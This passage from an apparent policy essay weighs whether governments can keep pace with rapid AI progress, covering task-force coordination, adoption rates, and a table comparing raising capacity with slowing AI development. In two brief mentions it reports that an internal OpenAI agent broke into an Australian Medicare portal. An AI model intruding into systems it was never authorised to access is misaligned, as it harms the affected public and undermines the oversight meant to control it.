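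Coordination is also getting more complicated. The Justice Department has created its own Super Intelligence Task Force, which is the department's contact point for the main task force and absorbs an AI task force announced in January. National Law Review's *The Implications of DOJ’s New Super Intelligence Task Force* dates its founding memorandum to 13 October, two days before the main task force adopted its charter. A single contact point saves other agencies time, but a serious case may now have to pass through two task forces.

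The next serious incident will be a better test of government capacity than the number of meetings. Officials can count the days between when a company discovers the incident and when the government hears about it. In the Medicare case, that gap was at least 29 days.

### Reasons to expect less pressure

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that AI is a "normal technology" whose effects on society will arrive slowly, even if laboratories make rapid progress, because people and organisations take a long time to adopt it. A hospital that buys a better diagnostic system, for example, still has to test it, train staff and settle who is liable for mistakes.

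Adoption figures give some support for this. The Federal Reserve Bank of Minneapolis reported in August 2026 that the share of US firms using AI had risen from 18% to 22% in eight months. At that rate, the share doubles about every 28 months. If demands on government grew at the same pace, a government whose capacity doubled every 24 months would stay ahead.

But some demands on governments do not depend on how widely AI is adopted. The agent that broke into the Medicare portal was an internal OpenAI system, and it caused a problem without any Australian organisation having to buy or install anything. Slow adoption probably gives governments more time to deal with changes to jobs, schools and medicine. It gives them much less extra time to deal with cyberattacks or dangerous experiments, because a single laboratory or criminal group can carry these out.

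AI systems that improve AI research could also produce only a burst of progress that fades, if each round of improvements is harder to find than the last. MacAskill and Moorhouse themselves put the chance of a self-sustaining software feedback loop at roughly even. The steady rise in Epoch's index is some evidence that no such loop had started by September 2026, though an index built from tests might not detect a loop's early stages. The absence of a loop would weaken the case for a very sudden acceleration, but it would not refute the conservative scenario, which assumes no loop.

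AI might also expand government capacity as fast as it adds to the load. If both doubled every four months, the load in the example would stay at half of the government's capacity indefinitely. The gains measured so far are much smaller. Staff at the work and pensions department reported saving 19 minutes a day, about 4% of a working day. Even if all of that time went into decisions, it would delay the point at 4.8 months when the load overtakes capacity by only about nine days.

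Current systems are more capable than the ones in that trial, so the gain could grow. Larger gains would come from letting software make reversible decisions under rules that ministers have approved. MacAskill and Moorhouse recommend building such tools early and removing bureaucratic obstacles to using them, which seems worthwhile under almost any forecast.

### Slowing AI development instead

A government can also try to reduce the demands on it by slowing AI development. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (September 2026), Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, called for outside evaluators inside AI companies, coordination between companies on the pace of progress, and cooperation between countries. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, agreed that the industry needed to pace itself. Both men know the technology well, but their companies might benefit if an agreed pace made it harder for rivals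 to catch up.

The basic argument for pacing is that it gives institutions more time to learn from each generation of AI systems before the next arrives. The next table uses the earlier example to compare pacing with raising capacity.

| Change | Overtaken after, if load doubles every 4 months | Overtaken after, if load doubles every 12 months |
|---|---|---|
| None | 4.8 months | 24 months |
| Capacity doubles once at the start | 9.6 months | 48 months |
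| Capacity then grows twice as fast | 6 months | Never |
| Load grows half as fast | 12 months | Never |
| Load stops growing for the first six months | 12 months | 36 months |

Each later row changes one thing from the first row. When load doubles yearly, a government can keep up by growing its capacity faster, without slowing anyone else. When load doubles every four months, growing capacity faster gains little more than a month, while slowing the load gains seven months. Slowing the load is therefore most valuable when governments would find it hardest to manage alone.

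The US government has refused to slow AI development. It argues that excessive regulation could make the US less competitive with China, and Financial Express quotes Clayton as saying, "The risk of not being first is high." Duball's *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* describes the September accord as a continuation of self-regulation. A country that slows down alone could lose influence over how others use AI and still face attacks by systems built elsewhere.

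This objection is partly right. Suppose half of the load comes from developers who agree to halve their pace, and the other half from developers who don't slow down. With an original doubling time of four months, load exceeds capacity after about 6.5 months, compared with 12 if everyone had slowed down. Half the participation gives less than a quarter of the gain because the faster developers soon account for most of the load. This is a good argument for seeking an agreement with China and other developers, but a weaker one for not trying. The calculation assumes that the slower developers' share of the load is no more dangerous than the rest.

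Most governments have little control over the pace of AI development. Australia can't slow down OpenAI's research, though it can set conditions for companies that operate there, such as reporting a breach within a day. Slowing AI development would also delay useful things, including new medicines and better defences against AI-enabled attacks. Extra decision-making capacity is useful in a flood or a war even if AI progress stalls, so a government can start building it without first settling whether AI development should slow down.

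A government that opposes slowing down today could still write a plan for a pause in case it changes its mind. The plan could, for example, require a formal review after two consecutive quarters in which serious AI incidents double and unanswered questions accumulate. Ministers could refuse a pause at that review, but they would have to decide by a deadline.
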